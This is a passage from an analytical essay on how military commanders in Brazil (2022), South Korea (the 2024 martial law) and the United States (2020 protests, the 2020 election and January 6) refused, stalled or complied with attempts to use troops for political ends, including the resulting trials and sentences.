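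The United States had also made clear that it opposed a coup. The CIA director, William Burns, reportedly told Bolsonaro's aides in 2021 that the president should stop casting doubt on the voting system. In July 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke in Brasília about the need for civilian control of armed forces. Brazilian officers value American training and equipment, so these messages probably made a coup less attractive. But the navy had much the same reasons to heed them, so American pressure does not explain why Garnier answered differently.

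Freire Gomes raised both practical doubts and objections of principle with Bolsonaro, so the practical doubts probably mattered to him at least as much. The evidence that Baptista acted on principle is somewhat stronger, because he told Bolsonaro that the claim of fraud was false. It is much harder to tell what either commander would have done if the election had been closer or the high command had favored a coup.

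### The convictions and where the sentences stand

On September 11, 2025, the panel convicted Bolsonaro and seven allies. Labour Solidarity's *Brazil's Supreme Court Sentences Bolsonaro to 27 Years for Attempted Coup* and Correio Braziliense list the main sentences. In November the panel convicted eight more military officers and a federal police officer, with sentences of up to 24 years. In December it convicted five more people, including Fernandes. *STF condena núcleo 2 do golpe* (Patriolino and Mac Cord, 2025) reports Fernandes's sentence. International IDEA's *Brazil* (2025) reports 29 convictions in all.

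| Defendant | Role | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Jair Bolsonaro | President and retired army captain | 27 years, 3 months |
| Mário Fernandes | Retired general who wrote the assassination plan | 26 years, 6 months |
| Walter Braga Netto | Retired general and Bolsonaro's running mate | 26 years |
| Almir Garnier | Navy commander | 24 years |
| Augusto Heleno | Retired general and security adviser | 21 years |
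| Paulo Sérgio Nogueira | Retired general and defense minister | 19 years |

Bolsonaro's conviction became final in November 2025. The Supreme Court explained that a further appeal would have required two votes to acquit, and he had only one (STF, 2025). He is now serving his sentence at home because of poor health.

In 2026 Congress passed a law that changes how judges calculate sentences for these crimes. It could also help more than 450 people jailed over the January 8 attack, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026). The Supreme Court first suspended the law, but six of its ten members had voted to uphold it by December 6. The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026) reports that Moraes is expected to decide on any reduction in Bolsonaro's sentence, and that the size of the reduction is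 still unclear.

The convicted officers have also kept their ranks so far. Brazil's highest military court may not decide until 2027 whether to strip Bolsonaro and four senior officers of their ranks, according to Imirante's *STM deve julgar perda de patente de Bolsonaro e generais em 2027* (2026). Bahia Notícias' *Ala de tribunal militar deve rever provas do STF para manter patente* reported that some of the court's judges were expected to re-examine the evidence to let Heleno and Nogueira keep theirs.

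### The dispute over what the refusal proves

Verfassungsblog's *Bolsonaro's Conviction* (2025) criticizes the justices for praising two commanders as heroes and treating the convicted officers as isolated offenders in a professional institution. Of the 34 people prosecutors charged, 24 were military personnel, many of them influential and admired. The armed forces had also helped Bolsonaro cast doubt on the voting system and had failed to discipline serving generals who campaigned for him, so on this view the commanders' refusal was an exception after years of cooperation.

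More broadly, the essay criticizes the judgment for not challenging the military's belief that it has a legitimate political role. Many officers and Bolsonaro supporters cite Article 142 of the constitution, which gives the armed forces the task of guaranteeing the constitutional powers. They read it as permission to intervene when the branches of government clash, a claim much like that of Turkey's guardian officers. Police found a coup plan named "Operation 142".

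The Supreme Court had rejected that reading in a separate case in 2024, after the coup attempt. Justice Flávio Dino proposed sending the ruling to every military unit and school, according to Brasil de Fato. But a ruling may not change what officers believe, and the essay notes that most of the reforms civil-military experts have long sought have not been made.

Defenders of the judgment reply that convicting generals was new. Brazil has had several coups and coup attempts since 1889, and Meyer and Bustamante describe a custom of granting amnesty to the officers involved. As recently as 2010, the Supreme Court upheld an amnesty covering crimes committed under the military dictatorship of 1964 to 1985. If a future president asks an officer to join a coup, the officer now knows that agreeing can lead to decades in prison, though large sentence reductions would weaken that deterrent.

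The trials did less to discourage officers from staying silent about a plot. A congressional inquiry accused Freire Gomes of dereliction of duty, but he appeared at the trial as a witness, not a defendant. Verfassungsblog points out that the two commanders did nothing to stop Bolsonaro beyond refusing to join him. Their private refusal was enough to keep the decree unsigned, but it left the plotters free to continue, and the attack on Brasília followed within weeks.

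## South Korea in 2024, where generals complied and lower ranks stalled

Brazil's army commander refused before the president had signed anything. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol needed certain generals to send troops, and they did, so any refusal had to come from officers below them after the operation had begun.

Yoon, a conservative, faced a National Assembly that the opposition controlled. The Democratic Party alone held 171 of its 300 seats, and since 2022 the Assembly had introduced 22 impeachment motions against senior officials. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or a similar emergency, but the president must lift it if a majority of all members demand it. To keep martial law in force, Yoon therefore had to stop 151 lawmakers from meeting and voting. Won's *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* explains that Yoon had no lawful way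 to do this, because martial law gives a president no power over the Assembly.

### The night of December 3

Yoon declared martial law on television at about 10:28 p.m. Around 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the Assembly, and some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in.

The planners had divided the military work among a few commands. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun's Special Warfare Command and Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo's Capital Defense Command sent troops to the Assembly. Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung's Defense Counterintelligence Command was to arrest politicians and secure the servers of the National Election Commission. Moon Sang-ho's Defense Intelligence Command was to detain the commission's staff.

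Kwak's special forces needed permission to fly helicopters through Seoul's airspace. At 10:46 p.m., Colonel Kim Moon-sang, the operations chief of the Capital Defense Command, refused because they would not clearly state the flight's purpose. He refused three times in all. The helicopters landed at about 11:40, some 40 minutes late, according to Won (2025) in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*.

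At 11:25 Yoon made the army chief, Park An-su, martial law commander. Park issued a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's, and asked the national police chief to close the Assembly building. Police then kept everyone out, lawmakers included.

More than 200 soldiers had reached the grounds by around midnight, while Assembly staff piled up objects to block the doors. At about 12:30 a.m. Yoon phoned Kwak. *Three commanders who took the stand as witnesses in the trial* (Lim, 2025) reports Kwak's testimony that Yoon mentioned the quorum for a vote and told him to break down the door and drag people out. Yoon similarly ordered Lee to have soldiers enter the chamber and carry lawmakers out one by one.

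Soldiers broke second-floor windows and climbed in at about 12:45, and staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers on live television. Meanwhile, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command had received an order to bring lawmakers out, but he told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki of the special forces had orders to remove lawmakers and disperse the crowd but did little to comply.

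At 1:01 a.m. the 190 lawmakers who had made it into the chamber voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law. The soldiers soon began to leave. Yoon waited until 4:27 to announce that he would comply, and his cabinet lifted martial law three minutes later.

The operation at the election commission went more smoothly for Yoon. About 300 soldiers took control of its offices. According to the *Full English Translation of the Constitutional Court's Ruling on the Impeachment*, they confiscated the phones of staff on duty and filmed the computer systems without a warrant.

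Colonel Yoon Bi-na, the Defense Counterintelligence Command's chief lawyer, and all six of her colleagues objected to seizing the election commission's servers because a search without a specific criminal allegation would be illegal. Some of the command's soldiers went to a convenience store and ate instant noodles instead of entering the commission, according to The Korea Times' *Neuroscientist's book on psychology of obeying unlawful orders resonates in Korea*.

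### How Yoon secured the generals

South Korean law allows the ministers of defense and the interior to propose martial law to the president. By December 2024, graduates of Yoon's high school in Seoul held both posts, and Yeo, whose unit was to make the arrests, had also graduated from there. The defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had his own following among military academy graduates. Wang (2025), in *Who do the soldiers stand for?*, says that Kim promoted his academy juniors to three-star rank and gave them the operation's main tasks.

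Roh Sang-won, a retired general and former head of the Defense Intelligence Command, used his influence over promotions to recruit officers. Financial News (2026) reports that he took 15 million won, about $11,000, from a colonel who wanted to become a brigadier general. A court sentenced him to two years in prison for taking money for such favors. On the afternoon of December 3, he met officers in a fast-food restaurant to confirm their tasks for that night.

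The network also gave Yoon time to test his generals. Yeo testified that he knelt and begged Yoon to give up the idea of emergency powers after Yoon raised it at a dinner in May or June 2024. Kwak said that at a gathering on October 1, Yoon named politicians he wanted arrested, including the leader of his own party, and threatened to shoot them. Opposition lawmakers had been suspicious since July. According to GIGA, they challenged Yoon's military appointments and speculated that he was preparing for martial law.

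Yeo may have had doubts, but he complied. The court that later convicted him found that he had met Yoon and Kim repeatedly to discuss the plan. His notes listed the election servers, 14 people to arrest and places to hold them, and much of what happened that night matched the notes. Lee had written a memo the day before about using a counterterrorism unit to seal off the Assembly.

Most field officers had no such preparation. They had made no promises to Yoon, and many owed Kim nothing. The planners had also kept the operation secret from people they would need. Colonel Kim Moon-sang worked for Lee, one of the generals in the plot, yet he did not know why special forces were flying into the capital. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* cites a retired general who said field commanders received only broad instructions such as "occupy the National Assembly". Secrecy had protected the plan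 from leaks, but it also gave officers an honest reason to ask questions that night and wait for answers.

According to *The Soldier and the Democratic State*, members of the 707th Special Mission Group, the elite unit that flew to the Assembly, received the false explanation that the situation with North Korea was serious.

Wang instead explains the gap between the ranks by age and academy background. The generals were in their mid-fifties and had attended the academy, while the field officers who stalled were about ten years younger and had not. These differences may have mattered, but Wang compares only a handful of officers and picks the younger ones because they stalled. Others of similar rank obeyed. Kim Hyun-tae, who led the 707th, put his troops on the helicopters and directed the blockade in person, according to Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander,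 sentenced to 12 years* (2026).

### Whether soldiers or civilians saved the Assembly

Wang believes martial law would probably have succeeded if field officers had not stalled, and The Diplomat also says disobedient soldiers played a crucial role in its failure. GIGA instead credits opposition parties and citizens with stopping it, because significant parts of the deployed units complied.

The timing of the helicopters supports Wang. Soldiers entered the building 16 minutes before the vote. If they had landed 40 minutes earlier and moved at the same pace, they would have been inside at about 12:05. According to the Constitutional Court, Yoon told Kwak that the quorum did not seem to have been met, and Kwak placed that call at 12:30. If Yoon was right, soldiers arriving at 12:05 would have found too few lawmakers to hold the vote, and probably fewer people guarding the doors.

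The events at the election commission are better evidence for GIGA's argument. No crowd or lawmakers stood in the way there, and the soldiers took over the buildings. This suggests many units would obey an unlawful order that was easy to carry out. But occupying an office at night takes much less violence than dragging lawmakers out of a chamber, so the takeover does not show what the same soldiers would have done at the Assembly.

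Staff with furniture and fire extinguishers could not have held off special forces who were willing to shoot. About 685 soldiers went to the Assembly, and none fired at the crowd. The vote depended on this restraint, but only some of it was disobedience. Lee had told his troops to go unarmed, and Park had banned the special forces from using tasers and blank rounds, so a soldier who used little force may have been following orders.

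The evidence is also stronger for some acts of refusal than for others. The airspace refusals have recorded times and are consistent with the helicopters' late arrival. Cho's order at the bridge is consistent with his troops' absence from the Assembly. It is harder to verify that an officer already on the scene was deliberately slow, and once martial law had failed, every officer had a reason to claim reluctance.

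The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to both citizens' resistance and the restraint of soldiers and police, which is the most plausible explanation. The 40-minute delay would have achieved nothing if lawmakers had stayed at home, but without it they might have arrived too late. Even in GIGA's account, slow military mobilization gave them a chance to enter. The crowd and cameras probably also made soldiers more reluctant to use force, so the two kinds of resistance are hard to separate.

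The evidence that the army as a whole refused is weaker. Except for a few officers, the troops went where their commanders sent them. They withdrew after the Assembly voted, more than three hours before Yoon lifted martial law, which suggests that many commanders were willing to obey him until the vote gave them a clear legal reason to stop.

### Kwak Jong-keun and the commanders' trials

Kwak first became known as a general who had refused. Three days after martial law was declared, he told opposition lawmakers in an interview that he had been ordered to drag lawmakers out and had not done so. He later repeated his account of the order in court. Lee, also in court, denied that Yoon's words had referred to lawmakers, and Yeo declined to answer questions about the arrest teams.

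On September 21, 2026, the Seoul Central District Court nevertheless sentenced Kwak to nine years in prison. *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (최, 2026), a report on the Korean news site iNews24, explains the court's reasoning. The judges found that Kwak had played the most active part in sending special forces to the Assembly and trying to prevent the vote. Prosecutors wanted 20 years, but he received a shorter sentence because he gave a written statement early and testified consistently. The law under which the special counsel prosecuted him also required a reduction.

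Kwak's troops were already at the Assembly when he received the order to drag lawmakers out. Even if he balked at that order, he had carried out the earlier one to deploy them. Freire Gomes, who refused at an earlier stage in Brazil, was a witness, not a defendant. South Korea's police chief, Cho Ji-ho, made much the same mistake as Kwak. He did not help arrest the politicians on Yoon's list, but he had sent police to close the Assembly, and he was sentenced to 12 years in prison.

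The court similarly gave Lee some credit for sending his troops unarmed and Park some for banning tasers. But it said Lee's troops had not used violence partly because field officers and soldiers were passive and citizens resisted, and held that this did not excuse him.

The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) lists the five commanders' sentences, and Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* gives those from Yoon's trial in February. These are the main first-instance sentences for the events of that night:

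| Defendant | Role | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Life |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defense minister | 30 years |
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command | 18 years |
| Roh Sang-won | Retired general who helped plan the operation | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo | Head of the Capital Defense Command | 15 years |
| Moon Sang-ho | Head of the Defense Intelligence Command | 12 years |
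| Kim Hyun-tae | Commander of the 707th Special Mission Group | 12 years |
| Park An-su | Army chief and martial law commander | 10 years |
| Lee Sang-hyun | Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Head of the Special Warfare Command | 9 years |

Kim Hyun-tae was sentenced to three years more than Kwak, his superior. The judges criticized him for showing no remorse and for distorting the facts on his YouTube channel. The difference in their sentences gives officers a strong reason to tell the truth after a failed self-coup, but less reason to stop halfway through one.

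The courts acquitted defendants who may not have known what the operation was for. One of them, Ko Dong-hui, had helped secure the election commission's server room, but the judges were not convinced that he knew of any unconstitutional purpose. This is fair to officers whose superiors deceived them. It also means that planners can give subordinates less reason to refuse, and a better defense if they obey, by telling them very little.

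At Yoon's trial, the court held that sending armed troops to paralyze the Assembly was insurrection even without serious bloodshed. It sentenced him to life imprisonment rather than death partly because the plan was not very sophisticated and there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force. Yoon says he only meant to warn the opposition and the public, a defense the Constitutional Court had rejected when it removed him from office in April 2025.

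Both sides appealed. In October 2026 the special counsel again asked for the death penalty, although South Korea has not executed anyone since 1997, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). The court is due to rule on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

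### The drones sent to create a pretext

Around October 2024, about two months before Yoon declared martial law, the military secretly flew drones over Pyongyang, North Korea's capital. Courts found that Yoon had approved the flights to provoke the North into a response he could use as a pretext for martial law. One drone crashed, exposing classified information about South Korean operations and equipment, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

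In June 2026 a lower court sentenced Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years each for benefiting the enemy and abusing their authority, and Yeo to 15. On December 4 the Seoul High Court cut the terms to 23 years for Yoon and Kim and ten for Yeo. The appeal judges defined benefiting the enemy more narrowly, requiring actual harm to the country's military interests, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). They still called the attempt to provoke the North highly reprehensible. The former head of the Drone Operations Command received a suspended sentence.

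That appeal had only four defendants. Others must have prepared and flown the drones, but the operation needed far fewer people than the roughly 1,700 troops Yoon mobilized on December 3. It also looked like ordinary military work. A drone crew told to fly over an enemy capital has little way of knowing that the president wants a crisis for political reasons, with no crowd or television cameras there to make the purpose clear.

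The plan failed because North Korea did not respond with the provocation Yoon wanted. SBS Star reports that the lower court refused to treat this as a reason for leniency. But the lack of a provocation probably made refusal easier in December. With the country at peace, Kim Moon-sang could reasonably ask why special forces needed to fly into Seoul. If the North had attacked that week, he would have had much less reason to keep the helicopters waiting.

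## US military leaders and the protests of June 2020

In June 2020, President Donald Trump wanted active-duty troops to put down protests, but he never ordered them in. American military leaders, unlike South Korea's generals, therefore did not have to decide whether to obey an order to deploy. Trump's advisers argued against the idea in private, and some then objected in public.

Trump considered invoking the Insurrection Act, an 1807 law that lets a president use the armed forces against domestic unrest under certain conditions. This was not a self-coup, because he was not trying to disable Congress, the courts or an election.

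The protests began after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on May 25. Most were peaceful, but some led to looting and arson. In Washington, 49 officers of the US Park Police, the force that patrols federal parkland, were injured between May 29 and May 31. On the night of May 31, someone set a fire in the basement of St. John's Church, which faces the White House across Lafayette Square.

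### The argument in the Oval Office

On the morning of June 1, Trump demanded that the military put 10,000 active-duty troops on the streets immediately. Defense Secretary Mark Esper, Attorney General William Barr and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, all objected, according to a senior official quoted in CBS News' *Trump demanded 10,000 active-duty troops deploy to streets in heated Oval Office*.

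Esper wrote in his 2022 memoir that Trump also asked about the protesters, "Can't you just shoot them? Just shoot them in the legs or something?" Axios' *Scoop* published the passage shortly before the book's release. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2022), Esper said Trump had asked Milley this, and called it "a suggestion and a formal question". The Intercept (2022) described it as a request to have troops open fire.

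Because Trump asked instead of ordering, Milley and Esper could resist the idea without disobeying him. An order to shoot peaceful protesters would have been manifestly unlawful, and soldiers would have had to refuse it. They would have found it much harder to refuse an order simply to deploy. In a letter to Congress published by the Department of Defense (2020), Esper and Milley acknowledged that a president who invokes the Insurrection Act can send troops into a state without its approval.

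Milley's main objection was that active-duty troops were unnecessary. In July 2020 he testified that he had continually advised against using them because police backed by the National Guard could cope. The testimony is printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorities and Roles Related to Civilian Law Enforcement* (2021). According to Pion-Berlin and colleagues, the generals also warned Trump that using the Insurrection Act would hurt him politically. A private warning is the mildest form of refusal, and giving such advice is part of the legal duties of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

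### Guard troops in the city and soldiers outside it

Esper and Milley also offered Trump an alternative. On a call later that morning, they urged the nation's governors to call up their own National Guards. The official who spoke to CBS News said that otherwise active-duty troops would have been all over the country.

Esper told the governors that the way to control street violence was to dominate the "battle space". Several retired generals criticized the phrase. Two days later, at a news conference transcribed in Rev's *Secretary of Defense Mark Esper Press Conference Transcript* (2020), Esper said it was everyday military language for an area of operations, but that in retrospect he would have chosen other words.

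Esper wanted about 3,800 Guard members from elsewhere to join up to 1,200 from the District's Guard in Washington. He testified that eleven states sent troops, though his earlier letter had listed twelve. The state troops served under Title 32, so they stayed under their governors' command, and the Pentagon had to ask each governor's permission. Milley told the committee that military police were the first choice for handling unrest, but Representative Andy Kim noted that only about 5% of the 5,100 Guard members in the city were military police or the air force equivalent.

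Milley also recommended putting about 1,700 active-duty troops on alert near Washington, and Esper gave the order. They came from bases in North Carolina, New York, Kansas and Virginia, and included infantry as well as military police and engineers. The army's ceremonial regiment, the Old Guard, prepared to deploy with bayonets in scabbards and limited ammunition in pouches. None of these troops policed the protests. They began going home on June 5, and all had left by June 9.

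This move is hard to classify as either resistance or compliance. It may have partly satisfied Trump's demand while keeping active-duty troops off the streets, but it also put soldiers close by and ready in case he invoked the act. It was not passive resistance, since Trump had given no order to carry out slowly.

### Why police cleared Lafayette Square

Police drove protesters from the edge of Lafayette Square that evening, and minutes later Trump walked through the square to St. John's Church. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of U.S. Park Police Actions at Lafayette Park* (2021) concluded that the Park Police had cleared the area so that a contractor could safely put up a tall fence. It found that the evidence did not support the widespread belief that police had cleared the way for Trump.

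The timing largely supports that finding. The Park Police and the Secret Service were planning the operation before 10 a.m., and the contractor's workers and first truck arrived around 4 p.m. Park Police commanders first heard that Trump might visit sometime between mid-afternoon and 5 p.m. They were still waiting for enough officers, and the District's Guard did not arrive until 5:10. The operation began at 6:23 and ended at 6:50. Trump set out at 7:01, and work on the fence started at 7:30.

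Barr had come to the square at about 6:10 and asked a Park Police commander whether the crowd would still be there when the president came out. The commander, who said this was the first he had heard of a visit, replied, "Are you freaking kidding me?" He denied that Barr had ordered him to clear the square. An assistant chief of the city's police asked the Park Police to wait for the mayor's 7 p.m. curfew, but they did not wait.

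The inspector general's evidence is strongest on why the Park Police planned the operation. Investigators interviewed more than 20 Park Police and National Park Service officials, but did not seek to interview Barr or White House staff. They also did not seek interviews with Secret Service personnel about decisions that did not involve the Park Police. The Secret Service shared command of the operation, and its officers moved into the street at 6:16, before the first warning to the crowd. The review therefore leaves some doubt about whether the president's plans influenced anyone outside the Park Police.

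The finding also does not excuse how police treated the crowd. Many protesters could not hear the warnings, and federal prison officers fired pepper munitions from the park without provocation, according to *IG*, the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary of the review.

The military had only a supporting role in clearing Lafayette Square. Esper testified that Guard members held a fixed position behind the police and fired neither rubber bullets nor chemical agents. Neither he nor Milley could tell Congress who had ordered the clearing, which the committee's chairman, Adam Smith, found hard to believe. But later that night, helicopters from the District's Guard, including one with medical markings, hovered low over protesters. Esper ordered an inquiry the next day. The military took part in crowd control even though active-duty troops stayed out of the city, because the president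 already commanded the District's Guard.

### The walk to the church

Just after giving a speech threatening to send in the military if governors did not restore order, Trump walked to the church and posed for photographs outside. Esper walked all the way with him and appeared in some of the photographs. Milley, wearing a camouflage field uniform, went only part of the way. Smith said at the July hearing that the scene had quickly become a political advertisement.

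Esper's explanation changed. The Hill reported that he first said he had expected to talk to troops and look at a vandalized bathroom in the square. The next day he said he had known they were going to the church, but not that Trump planned a photo opportunity. In their letter to Congress, he and Milley wrote that they had wanted to see the damage and thank Guard members on duty. Esper also said he had known nothing about the police's plans for the square.

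Even if all of that is true, the walk made the military's leaders appear to support Trump's threat, hours after they had argued against carrying it out. This fits Brooks's warning that officers who think of themselves as apolitical may not notice when they are taking part in politics.

### The public statements

On June 2, Esper and Milley each sent a message to the armed forces. Esper (2020), in *Message to the Department*, wrote that the oath to the Constitution included a commitment to protect free speech and peaceful assembly. Milley (2020), in *Message to the Joint Force*, also linked the oath to these freedoms and asked commanders to remind their troops to follow the law. In a handwritten note below the typed text, he added that they would "stay true to that oath and the American people", as The Bulwark quoted it. The army secretary and the head of the National Guard Bureau sent similar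 messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Military leaders remind troops to uphold oath to Constitution as Trump threatens*.

Milley's memo was a cautious form of public signalling. It did not mention Trump or tell anyone to refuse orders, but it gave junior commanders something to cite if they were ordered to break up a peaceful protest. Milley also wrote that the National Guard was operating under the authority of state governors, which was true in the states but not of the District of Columbia's own Guard.

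Esper was more direct on June 3, telling reporters that active-duty troops should police Americans only as a last resort and in the most urgent situations, and that the country was not in one. "I do not support invoking the Insurrection Act," he said. Fortune (2020) reported that Trump confronted him in the Oval Office later that day and privately asked advisers whether Esper could still be effective. Trump fired him after the November election.

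Esper was a civilian, so his statement was not military refusal in the strict sense. But any order to deploy would have gone through him, because he was directly below the president in the chain of command. Both he and the attorney general had argued for the same position as Milley, so Milley was not a lone general opposing the civilians.

On June 3, James Mattis, a retired Marine general who had been Trump's first defense secretary, also criticized the president's threat to use troops and accused him of dividing the country. Other retired leaders, including former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, spoke out the same week. None of them had been given orders they could refuse, so their statements were not military refusal either. But unlike serving officers, they could properly criticize the president by name, and their fame made the dispute harder for the White House to dismiss.

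Milley apologized for the walk on June 11, in a recorded speech to graduates of the National Defense University. "I should not have been there," he said, according to Rev's *General Mark Milley Keynote Speech Transcript* (2020). He said his presence had created a perception that the military was involved in domestic politics. When Trump later berated him for apologizing, Milley replied that he had been apologizing for himself, not for the president, and that he could never allow anyone to politicize the uniform. By apologizing, Milley withdrew the endorsement his presence on June 1 had implied and warned the White House that he would not willingly appear in such a scene again.

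Milley had also considered resigning. In a draft letter quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Milley Drafted Fiery Resignation Letter After Lafayette Square Incident*, he wrote that he needed to step aside and let someone else try. He never sent it. Staying let him keep advising Trump and prevented Trump from choosing a more willing successor, but it also meant the public did not learn until 2022 how serious he thought the dispute was.

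### How much the objections achieved

Trump never invoked the Insurrection Act. The objections probably contributed to that, since he had demanded active-duty troops outright and his advisers mostly offered Guard members instead. Esper's statement then made it harder for Trump to change course. After June 3, sending in soldiers would have meant overruling a defense secretary who had just told the country that the situation did not justify it, and opponents could have quoted Esper in court.

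But none of the advisers could have stopped a determined president. Trump could have dismissed Esper that afternoon and given the order through a replacement. The order also became less attractive because thousands of Guard members were arriving and, by June 2 and 3, the Pentagon was already having troops put away weapons and helmets. Most of what is known about the Oval Office argument comes from participants, who had reason to emphasize their own resistance. Barr objected too, so it is impossible to say how much difference Milley's advice made.

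### Too compliant or too obstructive

Some critics thought Esper and Milley had gone along with too much by joining the walk and by moving troops toward the capital while telling the president he did not need them. The Intercept criticized Esper for waiting almost two years to disclose the remark about shooting protesters. The Bulwark blamed civilians more than officers, asking where Esper, the secretary of state and Republican senators had been, and warned that the country might have to rely on its "least democratic institution" to rescue democracy. Reporters also asked Esper why he had taken a week to address Floyd's killing when several service chiefs had wanted to speak sooner. He answered that most of the chiefs had wanted him to go first.

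The criticism of the walk is persuasive, and Milley accepted it. Esper's silence about the remark is harder to defend after he left office than in June 2020, when disclosing it might have ended his influence just as he was using that influence to keep troops out of the city. Trump fired him that November, but Esper did not make the remark public until 2022.

Conservative critics made the opposite charge after journalists Susan Glasser and Peter Baker published Milley's draft letter in 2022. RedState's *President Trump's Alleged War With His Generals Shows How the Military Is* (2022) complained that a clique of officers could no longer be relied on to do anything they did not want to do. The Western Journal's *General Mark Milley Vowed to 'Fight' Trump 'From the Inside' in 2020* accused Milley of undermining the president he was supposed to work for.

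Little that Milley did between June 1 and June 11 supports that charge. Military officers must obey an elected president, but they don't have to agree with him before he has decided, and federal law required Milley to give his advice. Members of both parties praised him and Esper at the July hearing. The argument against Esper's news conference is stronger, because a president should be able to weigh a lawful option without his defense secretary ruling it out on television. Presidents have sometimes used the act well. Esper reminded Congress that Eisenhower had invoked it in 1957 to protect Black students in Little Rock, over the resistance of the state's governor. Few people today would admire a defense secretary who had publicly opposed that deployment.

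The conservative critics have a stronger case about Milley's reason for staying. After deciding not to resign, he told his staff that he would "fight from the inside", even at the risk of a court-martial, according to Political Wire's *Inside the War Between Trump and His Generals* (2022), which quotes Glasser and Baker. They write that he wanted to stop Trump from doing more damage while still meeting his obligation to carry out orders, two aims that can conflict. A general who stays to fight the president can also damage civilians' trust in their officers, just as a resignation in protest can. National Defense University's *Damned Either Way*, a reading for officers, reproduces the journalists' article and asks readers what they would have done.

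## US military leaders from the 2020 election to the inauguration

About two months before the November 3, 2020, presidential election, General Milley wrote to two members of Congress that courts and Congress, not the military, would have to settle any dispute over the result. In a radio interview that October, he repeated that the armed forces had no role in the vote. President Trump lost to Joe Biden and refused to concede. On November 9, he dismissed Defense Secretary Esper, who in June had publicly opposed using troops against protesters, and made Christopher Miller, a counterterrorism official, acting secretary.

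Two days later Milley received a signed order to withdraw all US forces from Afghanistan by January 15. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that the administration dropped the order after discussing the risks and, on November 17, ordered a reduction to 2,500 troops instead. Presidents may lawfully bring troops home, so officers had a duty to advise Trump and then obey his decision. In December, some of Trump's allies proposed using soldiers to undo the election.

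### The proposals to use troops

On December 17, Michael Flynn, a retired general who had been Trump's first national security adviser, said on television that Trump could send the military into swing states and rerun the election there. A draft executive order dated the day before, which Trump never signed, would have directed the defense secretary to seize voting machines and report on them within 60 days. The deadline would have fallen in mid-February at the earliest, more than three weeks after the inauguration.

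Officers would have found Flynn's idea easier to reject than the draft order. No law lets a president rerun a state's election, but the draft order cited emergency powers over foreign interference in elections, which would have given it some appearance of legality.

On December 18 Flynn and the lawyer Sidney Powell argued their case to Trump at the White House, where the president's own lawyers objected. The same day, Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy and General James McConville, the army's chief of staff, said that the military had no role in determining the outcome of an American election. According to *DC National Guard Preparation for and Response to January 6th*, an appendix to the House January 6th Select Committee's report on the Capitol attack, McCarthy made the statement because a veteran reporter had asked him in a Pentagon hallway whether the army was planning to seize ballot boxes,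 and he worried that silence would frighten people. He expected Trump to fire him for it.

On January 3, all ten living former defense secretaries, including Esper, warned in a newspaper article that involving the military in election disputes would be dangerous and that officials who did so could face criminal penalties. McCarthy had worked for five of the ten.

These statements probably mattered most as a signal within the armed forces. A commander ordered to seize voting machines after December 18 would have known that the army's two most senior leaders had publicly rejected the idea.

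### Limits on the National Guard before January 6

Congress was due to count the electoral votes on January 6, and Trump had called his supporters to Washington for that day. A standing executive order delegates the president's daily control of the District of Columbia's National Guard to the defense secretary, who had delegated it to the army secretary. Miller, the acting defense secretary, and McCarthy, the army secretary, could therefore send the Guard to the Capitol without asking Trump.

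On December 31 the city's mayor, Muriel Bowser, asked for Guard members to manage crowds at Metro stations and block traffic, not to help with a riot. Major General William Walker, who commanded the District's Guard, said McCarthy at first resisted the request because granting it would look like military interference. McCarthy told the committee that he was mainly worried about weak command arrangements.

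Miller approved the request on January 4 with strict limits. Without his personal permission, Guard members could not receive helmets, body armor or batons, or touch protesters except in self-defense. A quick reaction force of 40 waited at a base in Maryland, and commanders could use it only as a last resort. Military officials barred Guard members from going east of Ninth Street, which kept them away from the Capitol. McCarthy insisted on approving a "concept of operations", a plan for what troops would do and where, before they took on a new task. He had learned to require this from the Guard's use of low-flying helicopters the previous June.

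Some Guard officers secretly ignored the limits. On the night of January 5, Colonel Craig Hunter had his troops load riot gear, including the forbidden batons, into their vehicles. "I wasn't going to have my soldiers unprepared," Walker told the committee. The officer in charge of the quick reaction force trained it for civil disturbance without telling army leaders. McCarthy later said that knowing about the training could have sped up his approval. The officers' disobedience better prepared the Guard for a riot, but because they hid what they had done, their superiors still believed the Guard was unready.

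The Capitol Police had not arranged for the Guard either. The Committee on House Administration's *National Guard Timeline* records that on January 3 two congressional security officials denied Chief Steven Sund's request for the Guard. The January 6th Select Committee describes a less definite exchange, in which Sund raised the idea, did not push it, and took the replies as a no.

### The delay on January 6

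The times in this table come mostly from the January 6th Select Committee, with the last few from the Pentagon's timeline and Walker's testimony to the Senate.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:57 or 12:58 | Sund asks the House sergeant at arms for the Guard, by Sund's account |
| 1:49 | Sund calls Walker for help |
| 2:10 | The Capitol Police Board approves Sund's request |
| 2:12 | Hunter learns of the attack and starts planning to move his troops |
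| About 2:30 | Sund, Walker and city officials plead with army generals on a conference call |
| 2:50 | The quick reaction force is on its bus in riot gear |
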